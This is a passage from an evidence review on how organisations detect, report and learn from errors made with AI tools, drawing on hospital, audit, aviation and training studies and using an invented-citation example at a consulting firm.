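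The study relies on what people remembered and did not measure whether MAIF made fewer errors or more money as a result. It does give a sense of the timescale. A firm that starts such a program when it buys an AI tool will probably have replaced the model several times before most of its staff believe the promise.

### From ordinary errors to errors made with AI

None of these company surveys asked about AI, but they should still be a fair guide to what happens after somebody notices an error. If the consultant finds out that the fifth study does not exist, he or she will probably report it sooner in an open firm than in one where people are afraid to admit errors.

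These findings are a poorer guide to errors that nobody discovers. When Van Dyck and colleagues asked the managers which errors they had been thinking of, the managers mentioned, for instance, misplacing a finished product and ordering the wrong supplies. In the interviews, somebody recalled hiring 17 temporary workers twice, through two agencies. People tend to discover errors like these without looking for them. Managers can judge only how people deal with known errors, so a firm could get an excellent score while unknowingly sending its clients false references every week.

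The kind of error matters too. Research that van Dyck and colleagues cite found that people took longer to deal with errors caused by a lack of knowledge or by misunderstood feedback than with errors of habit. They suggest that error management can still work for these errors but demands more skill. Accepting an invented study usually comes from a lack of knowledge, since the consultant doesn't know the literature well enough to notice that the study doesn't exist. Openness would not give her that knowledge, but it might make a colleague who has it more willing to help.

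Hofmann and Mark's study is more relevant than the company surveys to a hospital that uses AI to suggest doses, because the surveys did not measure safety. However, the study examined how nurses and their units dealt with one another's mistakes, long before nurses could consult an AI model.

The link between culture and results could be stronger for AI work because the work is complex, or weaker because the errors are hard to see. We can't tell from the older studies which effect will be larger.

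### A survey of leaders who work with AI

In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) come closer to answering the question. They developed questionnaires on how leaders behave when their teams use AI. One three-question scale, based partly on the work of van Dyck and colleagues, measures whether a leader treats AI-related mistakes as a chance to develop people. The same survey asked about the team's performance with AI, the adoption of AI and the management of its risks.

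In a sample of 202 leaders, general measures such as coaching and psychological safety explained about 13% of the differences in AI-enabled team performance. The leaders' AI-related practices explained another 28%. This improvement remained when the researchers tested their model on leaders they had left out of the calculation. The same practices explained only another 4% of the differences in decision speed, which was not statistically significant.

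The 28% figure is for five groups of practices combined, including explaining why the team uses AI and redesigning people's roles. Akben and Coyne do not give a separate figure for how leaders handle mistakes, so readers can't tell how much that scale contributed, if anything.

The leaders also rated both their own behavior and their teams' results in a single survey. The Dutch and German results for goal achievement have the same weakness, but it may be worse here because the leaders were describing themselves. A leader who is enthusiastic about AI might well report both good practices and good results. The practices explained an additional 44% of the differences in AI adoption but only 10% of the differences in organizational growth. Enthusiasm about AI would produce that pattern, but so would practices that mainly affect AI work.

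Of the general measures in the survey, managerial coaching was the most closely related to the scale for handling AI mistakes, with a correlation of only 0.27. Psychological safety was less closely related. Leaders who say they are good coaches, or whose teams feel safe, are therefore not much more likely than others to say they handle AI mistakes constructively. If their behavior matches their answers, a firm with good habits for ordinary errors can't assume that those habits extend to errors made with AI.

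Akben and Coyne did not count errors, which a more direct test would have to do. A consulting firm with many teams could start a program on AI errors in a randomly chosen half of them, and later have someone look up a sample of references from every team's finished reports. The firm should not rely on the errors that staff report, since those might increase just because people have become more open. If 4% of the references were normally false and the program cut this to 2%, the firm would need to check at least 1,100 references from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

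## Do people report the errors they make with AI?

The number of errors people report depends on how many they make, how many they notice, and whether they dare to speak up. Amy Edmondson, who later popularized the idea of psychological safety, came across this in a hospital study whose results at first seemed to be the opposite of what one would expect. AI complicates reporting because people who report an error made with AI also reveal that they used it.

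### Eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. Edmondson also sent 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists a survey about their unit, and 159 replied.

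Contrary to what Edmondson expected, the investigators found higher error rates on units whose members thought well of their nurse manager and of one another. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and their correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.74. Edmondson controlled for the severity of illness in case the better units had sicker patients, and the relationship became slightly stronger.

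She began to suspect that the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. Another researcher, who had not seen the survey answers or error counts, observed and interviewed the staff and ranked the eight units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. On the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers of punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

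Two other results fit this reading. Drug injuries that involved no error were unrelated to how staff rated their unit, so the higher-rated units were probably not just recording everything more thoroughly. The link with coaching was strong for errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports (0.79), but weak for errors they also found in the charts (0.31).

However, with only eight units, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.74 runs from almost zero to about 0.95, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. A direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also thought of her explanation after seeing the numbers, although the observer's ranking was then a fair test of it. She acknowledges that her data can't show whether open units make fewer errors,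 because nobody could count undetected errors.

Hofmann and Mark found fewer medication errors on the better units, but they counted only harmful errors, which are harder to hide. A manager who counts only harmful errors will get a figure less distorted by underreporting, but a consulting firm may have too few of them in a year to learn much from the count.

Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she saw were between small work groups in the same hospital, not between whole organizations. The consulting firm could also have one team that talks freely about false references and another that hides them, and an average score for the firm's culture would not show the difference.

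### Why a falling count can be bad news

Simple arithmetic shows how misleading a count of reports can be:

reports = errors made × share noticed × share reported

| Illustrative case | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 40% | 70% |
| Share of noticed errors reported | 25% | 80% |
| Reports | 10 | about 34 |
| Errors nobody noticed | 60 | 18 |

Unit B looks worse than Unit A because it reports more than three times as many errors, although it makes 40% fewer. If Unit B gradually became like Unit A, its reports would fall by 70% while its errors rose by two thirds. A manager who took the drop in reports as a sign of success would then praise the staff even though they were making more errors.

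Suppose a firm received ten reports of AI errors last year and five this year. A better model may have halved the errors. Staff may have noticed half as many because the remaining errors are subtler, or they may have stopped reporting after a colleague got into trouble. The firm can't tell which from the count alone. Growing use of AI should raise the number of reports. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Kemp (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, half of whom used AI in their job at least a few times a year, up from 46% one quarter earlier. If AI errors grew in proportion to the number of users, they would have risen about 9% in three months.

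The manager can learn more by having someone check a random sample of finished work. If the sample contains 20 errors and staff had already reported two of them, staff are reporting about 10% of errors, so ten reports suggest about 100 errors. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The firm may therefore have made as few as 30 errors or as many as 800, but even 30 is well above the ten reported.

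This kind of audit is in one way easier for AI errors than for the medication errors Edmondson's investigators looked for. An invented study stays in the report, so anyone can check a year later whether it exists, but a wrong dose may leave no trace unless a nurse wrote it down.

### How many people hide their AI use

A consultant who reports an invented study also reveals to her manager that she used a model to find her sources. How much this matters depends partly on how many people keep quiet about using AI, and survey estimates of that vary widely.

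Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used an AI tool that their employer banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the share of office workers who secretly use banned tools at 66%. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, however, nearly 80% of 1,006 American knowledge workers said they were entirely open with managers and colleagues about their AI use.

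The surveys asked different people different questions, and the companies behind them often have something to sell. Deloitte advises firms on AI, and Atlassian makes software for teams. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is somewhat more reassuring because a university was involved, though KPMG is also a consulting firm. In that survey, 57% of employees who use AI at work admitted they had not been fully transparent about it, for instance by presenting AI-generated content as their own. Someone who did this once but is usually open could answer both surveys truthfully and be counted in both the 57% and Atlassian's 80%.

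People may also underreport their AI use to researchers. *Underreporting of AI use* (2024) surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The paper attributes the gap mainly to a wish to look good. Students may also overestimate their peers' use, and they have exam rules to worry about that employees don't.

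The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 56% of employees who use AI had made mistakes in their work because of it, although 25% said this happened only rarely. Many people therefore notice at least some of their AI errors. Also, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. If these employees report an error, they may also be admitting that they broke a rule they aren't sure exists.

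This weakens the usual promise not to punish honest mistakes. The consultant made an error by accepting the invented study but committed a violation by knowingly using a banned chatbot, and could still be punished under a policy that forgives only errors. A stricter ban may not solve the problem. Employees were most likely to upload sensitive material or otherwise break AI rules if their organization had banned generative AI (67%), and least likely if it had no policy (33%). This doesn't prove that bans cause misuse, since organizations may have banned AI because staff were already misusing it.

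### Hiding AI where it is allowed

Rules explain only some of the secrecy about AI use. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers, none of whom worked in organizations that explicitly prohibited generative AI. Interviewees learned a lot from colleagues who shared what they knew, but they also saw the ability to remove every sign of AI from a text as proof of professional skill. The better people hid their use of AI, the less their colleagues could learn from them. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but they do show that people can hide their use of AI out of pride as well as fear.

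Freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) mostly disclosed their use of AI only when clients asked. Some thought it irrelevant because AI was "just a tool", while others feared that clients would value their work less. A firm may therefore learn more by simply asking, at least from people who don't think to mention it.

When people hide their use of AI, their errors are harder to notice as well as less likely to be reported. The colleague who reads the consultant's draft for style might look up the references if he knew that a model had supplied them, but he has no reason to because she has removed all signs of AI from the draft.

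*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) reports signs of a related problem in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic's AI interviewer conducted with workers. About 380 of the interviews touched on using AI in ways that could hide a worker's uncertainty. The workers created or allowed the concealment in 93.2% of these cases and resisted it in only 1.8%. The consultant might do the same by asking the model about heart monitoring instead of asking a colleague. Her draft would then look as confident as an expert's, and nobody would offer to help.

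Workers were more careful about whether they could vouch for their sources. Cases in which they took this care outnumbered cases in which they neglected it by 1.39 to 1 overall, and by 9 to 1 among scientists. One scientist checked every reference because reviewers who knew the subject would read the application. A consultant writing for a hospital manager may not expect expert readers.

Van Nuenen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the interviews. Its classifications matched those of two human coders well on most topics but poorly on this one, so the comparison between scientists and others is more trustworthy than the exact ratios. People willing to discuss their AI use with an AI interviewer are also probably less secretive than average.

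### What disclosure costs

People have some reason to fear that using AI at work will hurt their reputation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* describes four experiments with 4,439 participants. The researchers preregistered the experiments, committing to their predictions and methods in advance. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way.

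In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants that disclosing the use of AI reduces trust, whether the disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a person had reviewed the AI's output did not help.

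Other studies kept the work identical. In an experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025, *Research*), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped to write the code. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, who may therefore have more to lose by reporting an AI error. Atlassian showed 961 knowledge workers the same e-mail from a hypothetical colleague. Those who read that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project.

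*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people give less help to colleagues who work with AI, because they see these colleagues as dependent on it. This could make it harder for a team to detect and correct AI errors, even if everybody admits them.

These experiments tested what happens when someone admits to using AI, not when someone admits to an error made with it. The penalty for admitting an error is probably larger, since the consultant would be confirming what her colleagues suspect about people who rely on AI. But they might also respect her for catching the error.

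Ober also reports that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the use of AI. This gives the consultant a reason to come forward if she expects the hospital to look up the study, but staying quiet looks safer if she thinks nobody will. Regular spot checks could therefore encourage reporting.

The penalty varies between teams. Atlassian found that people who said their own team celebrates AI use saw the AI user as hardly any lazier, and as more efficient. But these people weren't randomly assigned to their teams. People who like AI tend to work where others like it too, so a firm can't assume that celebrating AI would remove the stigma. Celebrating AI could also discourage employees from reporting AI errors, if doing so makes them look opposed to AI.

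### Who stays silent about harmful output

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

The figures come from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists respondents in the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Australia, although HRreview places them in the UK. Half of the 2,400 respondents were senior executives. The other half were non-technical employees who already used AI, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), so the survey leaves out programmers and anyone who avoids the tools.

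The polling firm Workplace Intelligence collected the answers between December 2025 and January 2026. The firm's *Case Study* advertises the survey with a list of media that covered it and a quote from a Writer executive praising the firm for attracting attention and sales leads. Both companies have more reason to look for exciting results than unexciting ones. They were also careless with at least one number. The share of executives who couldn't stop a rogue AI agent is 23% on Writer's download page but 35% in its article.

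Even if the percentages are accurate, they don't support the headline. The survey shows that 30% of employees felt unsafe, but not that they stayed silent, and it is unclear how many of them were among the 28% who had seen harmful output. The contrast with the executives is also weaker than it looks. If 70% of a company's employees feel safe, an executive who says that employees are comfortable is right about most of them, but wrong about the 30% whose reports the company is most likely to miss.

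An employee may also keep quiet about an error because she isn't sure whether the model failed or she prompted it badly. In *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, Seth and Edmondson (2026) argue that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", which undermines people's confidence in the model and in their own judgment. A team can ask a colleague why they made a mistake, but it is much harder to find out why a model did.

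Seth and Edmondson recommend that leaders treat the introduction of AI as something the team has to learn together, encourage experiments and admit their own mistakes. Edmondson saw open managers do the same in the hospitals, but the recommendations come from a business magazine article and not from a test with AI users. The fear of blame found in the hospital study should also apply to errors made with AI, because employees still answer to the same boss. The study is less useful for understanding AI users' uncertainty, because a nurse who discovers that she hung the wrong bag knows what the error was.

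### What gets people to report

Reporting systems try to make reporting safer and more worthwhile. The best-known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It takes confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes names and other identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a newsletter, so pilots can see that somebody reads them.

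Pilots clearly use the system, but its popularity can't show how much safer it has made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also changed a great deal since 1976. It is a useful model for people who aren't sure whether they broke a rule. A similar waiver would cover a consultant who didn't know that the firm had banned a chatbot, but not one who knew. A firm that wants to hear from consultants who knew has to go further than aviation and also forgive the undisclosed use of AI, at least when they report their errors promptly. Whether such leniency makes people careless is a separate question.

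Confidentiality is harder to copy. A pilot who reports to a national system is one of thousands, but in a firm with three health consultants, a report about an invented cardiology study would immediately identify the consultant who filed it. The firm also has to tell the hospital about the error. It can still leave the consultant's name out of what it sends other teams, and let people report near misses anonymously.

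A study of German medical practices suggests that fear isn't always the main obstacle to reporting errors. For *Supporting Error Management and Safety Climate in Ambulatory Care Practices*, Müller, Lüttel and colleagues worked with 184 practices over 17 months. German law requires these practices to have error management, but there is no penalty for ignoring the requirement. The researchers gave each practice €400, an introductory workshop, report forms and instructions for team meetings, and offered newsletters and further courses.

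Among the 78 practices that answered all three short surveys, 76% introduced or changed a reporting system. The share that had exchanged information about error management with outsiders rose from 23% to 59%. In a longer questionnaire, the average rating for how well practices dealt with errors rose from 3.95 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. People also became more confident that they knew how to analyze an incident and prevent the next one (3.83 to 4.17).

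Staff had little fear of reporting before the program, so it hardly changed. When asked whether mentioning an incident might get them into trouble, they gave an average rating of 1.47 before the program and 1.48 after it, where 1 meant complete disagreement. They seem to have lacked a form, a fixed item on the meeting agenda and some idea of what to do with a report. If the same is true of the consulting firm, a short form and someone to send it to would achieve more than another speech about openness.

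The study had no control group, and Müller and colleagues point out that safety ratings tend to rise in control groups too. The practices volunteered, so they were probably more open to error reports than most. One dropped out because its owner didn't want outsiders to learn about errors there. The study also didn't measure whether staff reported more errors than before. The researchers received 280 incident reports, but they had asked each practice three times to submit one, so the total mainly reflects how cooperative the practices were.

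UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI. Employees would use a short form to report near misses, such as an invented citation that someone caught before publication. The form would record what the employee was trying to do, which tool they used, what went wrong, whether the output reached anyone and what prevented harm. Managers would thank the person, deal with any immediate danger and explain what happens next. UNLEASH warns that a sudden absence of reports deserves scrutiny while AI use is growing. This follows from the arithmetic above. The proposal is sensible, but UNLEASH presents no results from a company that has tried it.

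A firm can detect some AI errors without relying on staff to report them. Software that looks up every cited title can record each invented one, so fear and forgetfulness don't affect the count of those errors. It can do the same for an agent that works overnight with nobody watching. But University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70% of employees who use AI at work use free public tools, while only 42% use tools from their employer. If managers used the software's records to judge individuals, staff could easily do more of their work in a private chatbot, where the firm keeps no records.

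## Do teams learn from a model's mistakes?

After someone reports an AI error, the firm still has to prevent it from recurring. People often just fix the error and carry on, which is especially tempting with AI because a fix may take only seconds. The model usually doesn't learn from the correction, so the firm has to record the lesson elsewhere or train its staff to notice similar errors.

### Nurses who fixed things themselves

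Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, describe 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 things that went wrong, about one every 75 minutes. Of these, 166 were what they call problems, such as a missing medication or broken equipment. The other 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medication for an entire shift.

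For 93% of the problems, the nurses did just enough to continue caring for the patient. For example, a nurse who ran out of clean linen at night took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues, which may have left that unit short. Nurses also drew someone's attention to the problem in only 7% of cases, even though the researchers counted brief mentions.

In one of these rare cases, an intensive care nurse moved a sleeping child to another unit and left him there in a specialized bed that had to go back to intensive care. The receiving nurse returned the bed, then phoned the intensive care manager so that the manager could explain the rule to the nurse who had left it. She began the call by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

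The nurses worked hard, and most of those observed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. But their hospitals valued people who solved problems alone, gave them no spare time and kept managers away from daily work. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% thought their manager expected them to cope by themselves. Most of those asked also said they enjoyed working around obstacles. A firm that promises not to punish errors removes only one of these reasons for keeping quiet.

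Quick fixes are often sensible. The nurses spent about 33 minutes per eight-hour shift on them, or roughly five minutes per problem, and nobody could trace the causes of six or seven problems per shift. But a problem that takes a nurse five minutes every week takes her more than four hours a year. It makes sense to trace the causes that recur or could do serious harm, but nobody can tell which ones recur if each nurse fixes her own problems without telling anyone.

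If the consultant notices that the fifth study doesn't exist, she can fix the problem even faster, by deleting it or asking the model for another in less than a minute, so she has little reason to mention the error. The following week a colleague may ask the same model for studies on diabetes and fail to notice an invented one.

The reasons Tucker and Edmondson give should apply to AI errors that people notice, because office workers also lack time and like to seem competent. The 93% figure may not apply, since nurses work under unusual pressure with patients waiting. The study also provides little evidence about unnoticed hallucinations, because most of the nurses' problems were obvious to them.

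### Small errors are easy to forget

An AI error caught early usually does little harm, and Horvath found that people tend to learn less from such errors. However, Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020) found in *The more severe the merrier* that people prone to anxiety and worry saw less to learn in errors with severe consequences than other people did. A manager who dramatizes an AI's false reference to make it memorable may therefore discourage the most anxious employees.

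In a survey at two Dutch firms, 141 auditors each described a real error they had made and rated how much they had thought about it and learned from it. They also answered nearly all of van Dyck and colleagues' questions about error-management and error-aversion culture. The auditors reported learning more from errors with larger consequences, and an error-management culture did not significantly reduce this difference.

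Contrary to what the researchers expected, auditors who saw their firm as especially error-averse, meaning quick to blame people for errors, reported learning as much from small errors as from large ones. Perhaps some fear of blame made them take small errors seriously. But the average score for error aversion was only 2.87 out of 5, and the "especially error-averse" firms scored about 3.5, so the result is weak evidence about firms that punish people harshly. Auditors in a blaming firm may also feel obliged to say that they have learned from their errors.

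The researchers expected auditors to learn less from routine errors, such as forgetting to attach a document, than from errors that involve knowledge or judgment. They found no significant difference. An error-management culture seemed to help most under time pressure, but the evidence for this was weak.

These auditors were describing errors they recognized as their own. A consultant who blames the model for making up a study may see nothing to learn about her own work, even in a firm where she would have learned from a mistake she saw as hers.

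### Where to keep the lesson

Some chatbots save notes on a user's corrections and add them to later conversations, but often only for the same user, so colleagues don't benefit.

A firm can keep the lesson in several places, each with its own weakness.

| Where the firm keeps the lesson | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A test case | A saved request for cardiology studies, with a rule for marking the answers | It helps only if somebody runs it |
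| An instruction to the model | "List up to five studies, or fewer if you can't find five" | The model may not follow it |
| An automatic check | Software that looks up every cited title | It finds only the kind of error it was built to find |
| Staff knowledge | "This model invents sources on narrow medical topics" | People forget, leave or never hear about it |

Suppose the consultant's colleague tries to open the fifth reference before the report goes out and finds nothing. He removes the reference, then saves the request, the answer, the model's version and its settings, including whether web search was on. Without these details, nobody can investigate the error later.

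Someone at the firm then runs the same request many times, because a model can answer it differently each time. If the model invented a study in 10% of its answers, the chance of seeing no invented study would be 12% after 20 runs and 0.5% after 50.

In this imaginary case, 12 of the 50 answers contain an invented study. To find out why, she changes one thing at a time. Asking for "up to five" studies instead of "five" reduces the number to 9, which could easily be chance. Turning on web search reduces it to zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the firm also installs software that looks up every title.

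Next she tries requests on other medical topics, since a change that works for heart monitoring may not work for diabetes. Telling the model never to cite that study again would have been another quick fix. Once the changes work on several topics, the firm turns on search for everyone, tells the staff why and keeps the requests as a test. This is secondary error prevention. It probably takes a few hours, which is too long to spend on every false output but reasonable for one that could reach a client in any report.

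The firm also has to choose who runs the test when the developer releases a new model. If the new model passes without the extra instruction, the firm can delete that instruction. If nobody deletes outdated instructions, fixes for errors that no longer occur will gradually accumulate.

### Lessons that go out of date

A failure pattern is a type of task on which a model often goes wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

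coverage = the model's errors on this type of task ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on this type of task ÷ right answers on it

A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the model's errors, and one with a high error ratio gives people good reason to be wary when they recognize it. "Complex problems" might cover most errors, for instance, but it would be useless as a warning if the model solves most complex problems correctly.

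The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 school math problems and looked for types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who had memorized the older model's five weak spots would have avoided using GPT-4o on at least four types of problem where it no longer failed that often.

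Teams also need a different kind of lesson as models improve. If a model invents 4% of its references, a consultant who stops asking it for references gives up 24 real ones to avoid each invented one. Advice to look up every reference is more useful than advice not to use the model for references, and it stays useful for longer.

### Training people with their own errors

Because lessons about particular errors go out of date, a firm may do better to teach its staff how to deal with unfamiliar ones. Error-management training is meant to do this. Trainees learn the basics of a computer program, then work on difficult tasks with little guidance, so they are bound to make errors. The trainer tells them, for example, "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and reminds them to think about each error, but doesn't help them correct it.

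Conventional training gives people step-by-step instructions to prevent errors. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who favored this kind of guidance, thought that people learning without it would make damaging errors and do unnecessary work.

Keith and Frese compared the two approaches in a 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Some of the comparison groups received step-by-step training, while others explored freely without encouragement to make errors. The table gives the results as d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A positive d means the groups with error-management training did better.

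| What the studies measured | Studies | d |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 24 | 0.44 |
| Performance during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Performance after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Tasks similar to the practiced ones | 13 | 0.20 |
| New kinds of task | 11 | 0.80 |
| Tasks with clear feedback | 17 | 0.56 |
| Tasks with unclear feedback | 7 | 0.19 (not significant) |

The average person with error-management training did better than about 79% of the comparison group on new kinds of task, and better than about 58% on tasks similar to the practiced ones. A firm that only needs its staff to follow one fixed procedure can therefore just teach them that procedure.

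Encouraging trainees to learn from errors seems to help, but less than letting them explore. Error-management training beat step-by-step training by 0.58 standard deviations, but free exploration by only 0.19. Keith and Frese included 11 unpublished studies, so their average effect is less likely to be inflated by researchers publishing only their successes.

They attribute the benefit to two skills, emotion control and metacognition. Emotion control keeps frustration over an error from distracting the learner. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Trainees who have to correct their own errors learn to plan, monitor their progress and change an approach that isn't working. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers supported this explanation. Both skills should help most with tasks that come without instructions.

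This is promising for AI because most of the studies taught people to use software, and users of a model that changes several times a year keep facing new kinds of task. But as the tower experiment suggested, trainees may benefit only from errors they can see, such as a table that doesn't appear when they try to insert it into a document.

The meta-analysis gives some support to this concern. Error-management training had no significant benefit on tasks with unclear feedback, although the difference in benefit between tasks with clear and unclear feedback was also just short of significant. In one study, which Bandura coauthored, people learned to search an electronic database, where beginners can't easily judge whether the results are relevant. Those who received guidance and immediate correction did 0.73 standard deviations better than those who received error-management training. In another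 study of database search, people who received error-management training did 0.69 standard deviations better than the comparison group, but that group had explored without guidance.

The consultant is in much the same position as these database users. A trainer could let her practice requests freely but should then show her which references were invented. The benefit at work is still uncertain because none of the 24 studies measured how people later performed on the job.

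People can also learn from errors they didn't make. Keith and Frese describe an experiment in which firefighters read stories based on real incidents. Those whose stories included errors by the person in charge later identified more problems in new scenarios than those who had read only success stories. A firm could use its own collection of AI errors in the same way, which would also give people a reason to add to it.

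### Better judgment or less trust?

After people see an AI fail, they may become better at spotting its errors or simply trust it less. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. After training, she rejects 15 of the wrong ones. If she still rejects only 8 right answers, her judgment has improved. If she now rejects 32 right answers, she is more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A firm that counts only the errors she catches would see the same improvement in both cases.

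In a 2008 psychology experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Seeing the program fail on rare occasions during training made people check its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. Those who checked least were more likely to follow false advice.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that the lessons people learn from a program's mistakes can be very narrow. During training, some of their 24 participants experienced faults for which the program failed to raise an alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later overlooked fewer faults, but they checked the program's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong ones just as often. Similarly, a consultant who has learned to look for invented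 studies may still accept a real study that doesn't support the claim.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this older research, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Unlike with the systems in that research, users can ask a language model to explain an answer or supply sources. That could make errors easier to find, but a persuasive explanation could also hide them.

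In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience with a language model. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer, some always argued for the wrong one, and some argued for each half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

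So people can use a bad model repeatedly without discovering that it is bad. The experiment was short and used questions chosen for their difficulty, so experts working in their own field might do better. When people received feedback, an assistant that had been right half the time also swayed them less than an accurate one. But the consultant's task is harder because she has to find the one false reference among many real ones.

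General warnings seem to do little to help people tell a model's wrong answers from its correct ones. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. All the students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

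A practical workshop had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues report on 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop. Those 76 learned why models go wrong, discussed flawed answers and practiced judging and improving a model's responses. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

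Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, nearly as many as the other group (79.2%). After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and did modestly better on the problems. This pattern looks more like better judgment than general distrust of the chatbot.

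The evidence is still fairly weak. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop's effect on whether pupils accepted prompts did not differ significantly between good prompts and incomplete ones. The study also did not test whether pupils would check facts against another source, which the consultant needs to do. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI did not reliably predict how they behaved, so a firm shouldn't judge its training by asking staff how critical they have become.

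Teaching people a particular model's weaknesses can help them predict its errors. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use an AI for various multiple-choice questions. The researchers then taught participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became more accurate at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). But everyone saw the same questions twice, and the study had no untrained comparison group.

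The lesson also misled people on some subjects. Their accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary math but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't quite fit. A short, vague warning such as "it's bad at medicine" could cause the same problem at the consulting firm.

In an earlier study, people taught the same descriptions answered no more questions correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know that a model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. Training is therefore more useful to people who can look for the answer elsewhere. The consultant, for example, can search a medical database even if she knows little about cardiology.

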